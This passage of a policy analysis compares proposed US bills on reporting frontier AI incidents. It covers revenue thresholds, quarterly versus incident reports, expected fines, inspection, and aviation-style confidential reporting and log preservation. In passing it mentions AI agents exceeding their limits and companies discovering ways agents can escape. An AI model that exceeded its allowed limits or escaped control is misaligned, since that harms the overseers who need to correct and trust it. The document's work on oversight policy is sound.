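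The FRONTIER Act uses spending only as an additional test. To count as large, a developer must have trained or begun training a model above the compute threshold, spent at least $1 billion, and earned more than $50 million in revenue. A company that had raised $5 billion, trained a very powerful model and sold nothing would fail the revenue test. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but not register or send summaries about internal use. Yet officials would otherwise know least about a company that sells nothing. Congress could fix this by deleting the revenue test.

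### Regular reports or reports of incidents?

A reporting deadline that starts with an incident gets urgent news to officials quickly, but only if the company notices the incident and decides that it meets the definition. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that even Europe's broader definition could miss important cases. It cites two that came to light after the Hugging Face breach: a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and the June breach of an Australian government health portal.

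Quarterly reports are slower than incident reports but harder to avoid. A company that fails to send an incident report could say it read the definition differently. But if a quarterly form requires the number of times an agent exceeded its limits, the company has to give one, and knowingly giving a false number is a crime. Quarterly reports also show gradual changes that no single event would reveal, such as a rise in the share of research done by AI.

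The two work best together, and the FRONTIER Act includes both. But neither it nor Moran's bill would restore the most useful part of BIS's rule, advance notice of large training runs. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, supports that bill but wants it to require disclosure before training begins and before companies use models internally (MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*).

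### Who checks the reports?

Large fines do little to deter a company that expects to hide an incident successfully. Suppose a developer hides an incident for 60 days past the deadline. If each day counts as a violation, it could owe up to $120 million under Moran's bill and $60 million under the FRONTIER Act. But if it thinks it has only a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected fines are at most $12 million and $6 million. A company that would lose $50 million from a delayed launch would save money by not reporting. Raising the chance of discovery to one in two would bring the maximum expected fine under Moran's bill to $60 million, more than the cost of the delay.

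Inspection is one way to raise that chance. Moran's bill would let Commerce demand records and testimony to check whether a company had complied. The FRONTIER Act relies more on private assessors, who would send their reports to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit them first. Inspectors can be misled too, and they take time to learn how a company works, but an engineer is less likely to leave something out of a report if an assessor can read the same logs.

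### What aviation does differently

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake there. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Other AI companies are in a similar position to TWA's when one company discovers a way agents can escape and tells only its own staff.

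The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes. It soon decided that pilots would be more open with an agency that could not punish them, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. A pilot has to file within ten days to avoid a penalty, and the protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. NASA cautions that the reports can't show how common a problem is, because they are voluntary.

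Airlines must report accidents and the most serious incidents to the National Transportation Safety Board immediately, and its investigators can check the airline's account against the flight recorders. The board cannot fine anyone, and the law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. Airlines and pilots therefore have less to lose by being frank, and investigators have a good chance of catching them if they are not.

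Congress is considering parts of this system. A June bill, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), would set up voluntary reporting of AI flaws through NIST, which has no power to punish companies. Moran's bill would keep incident reports out of court, including criminal cases, though prosecutors could still use evidence they found independently. AI companies have no equivalent of a flight recorder. A rule requiring them to preserve complete logs of what their agents do, and to give those logs to investigators after a serious incident, would let officials check a company's account without taking its weights or training methods.

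Both Moran's bill and the FRONTIER Act would send incident reports to the Commerce Department, which also runs export controls. Congress could instead have the reports sent to a body with no power over exports or model releases, and require it to alert other agencies only when a report showed a serious danger.
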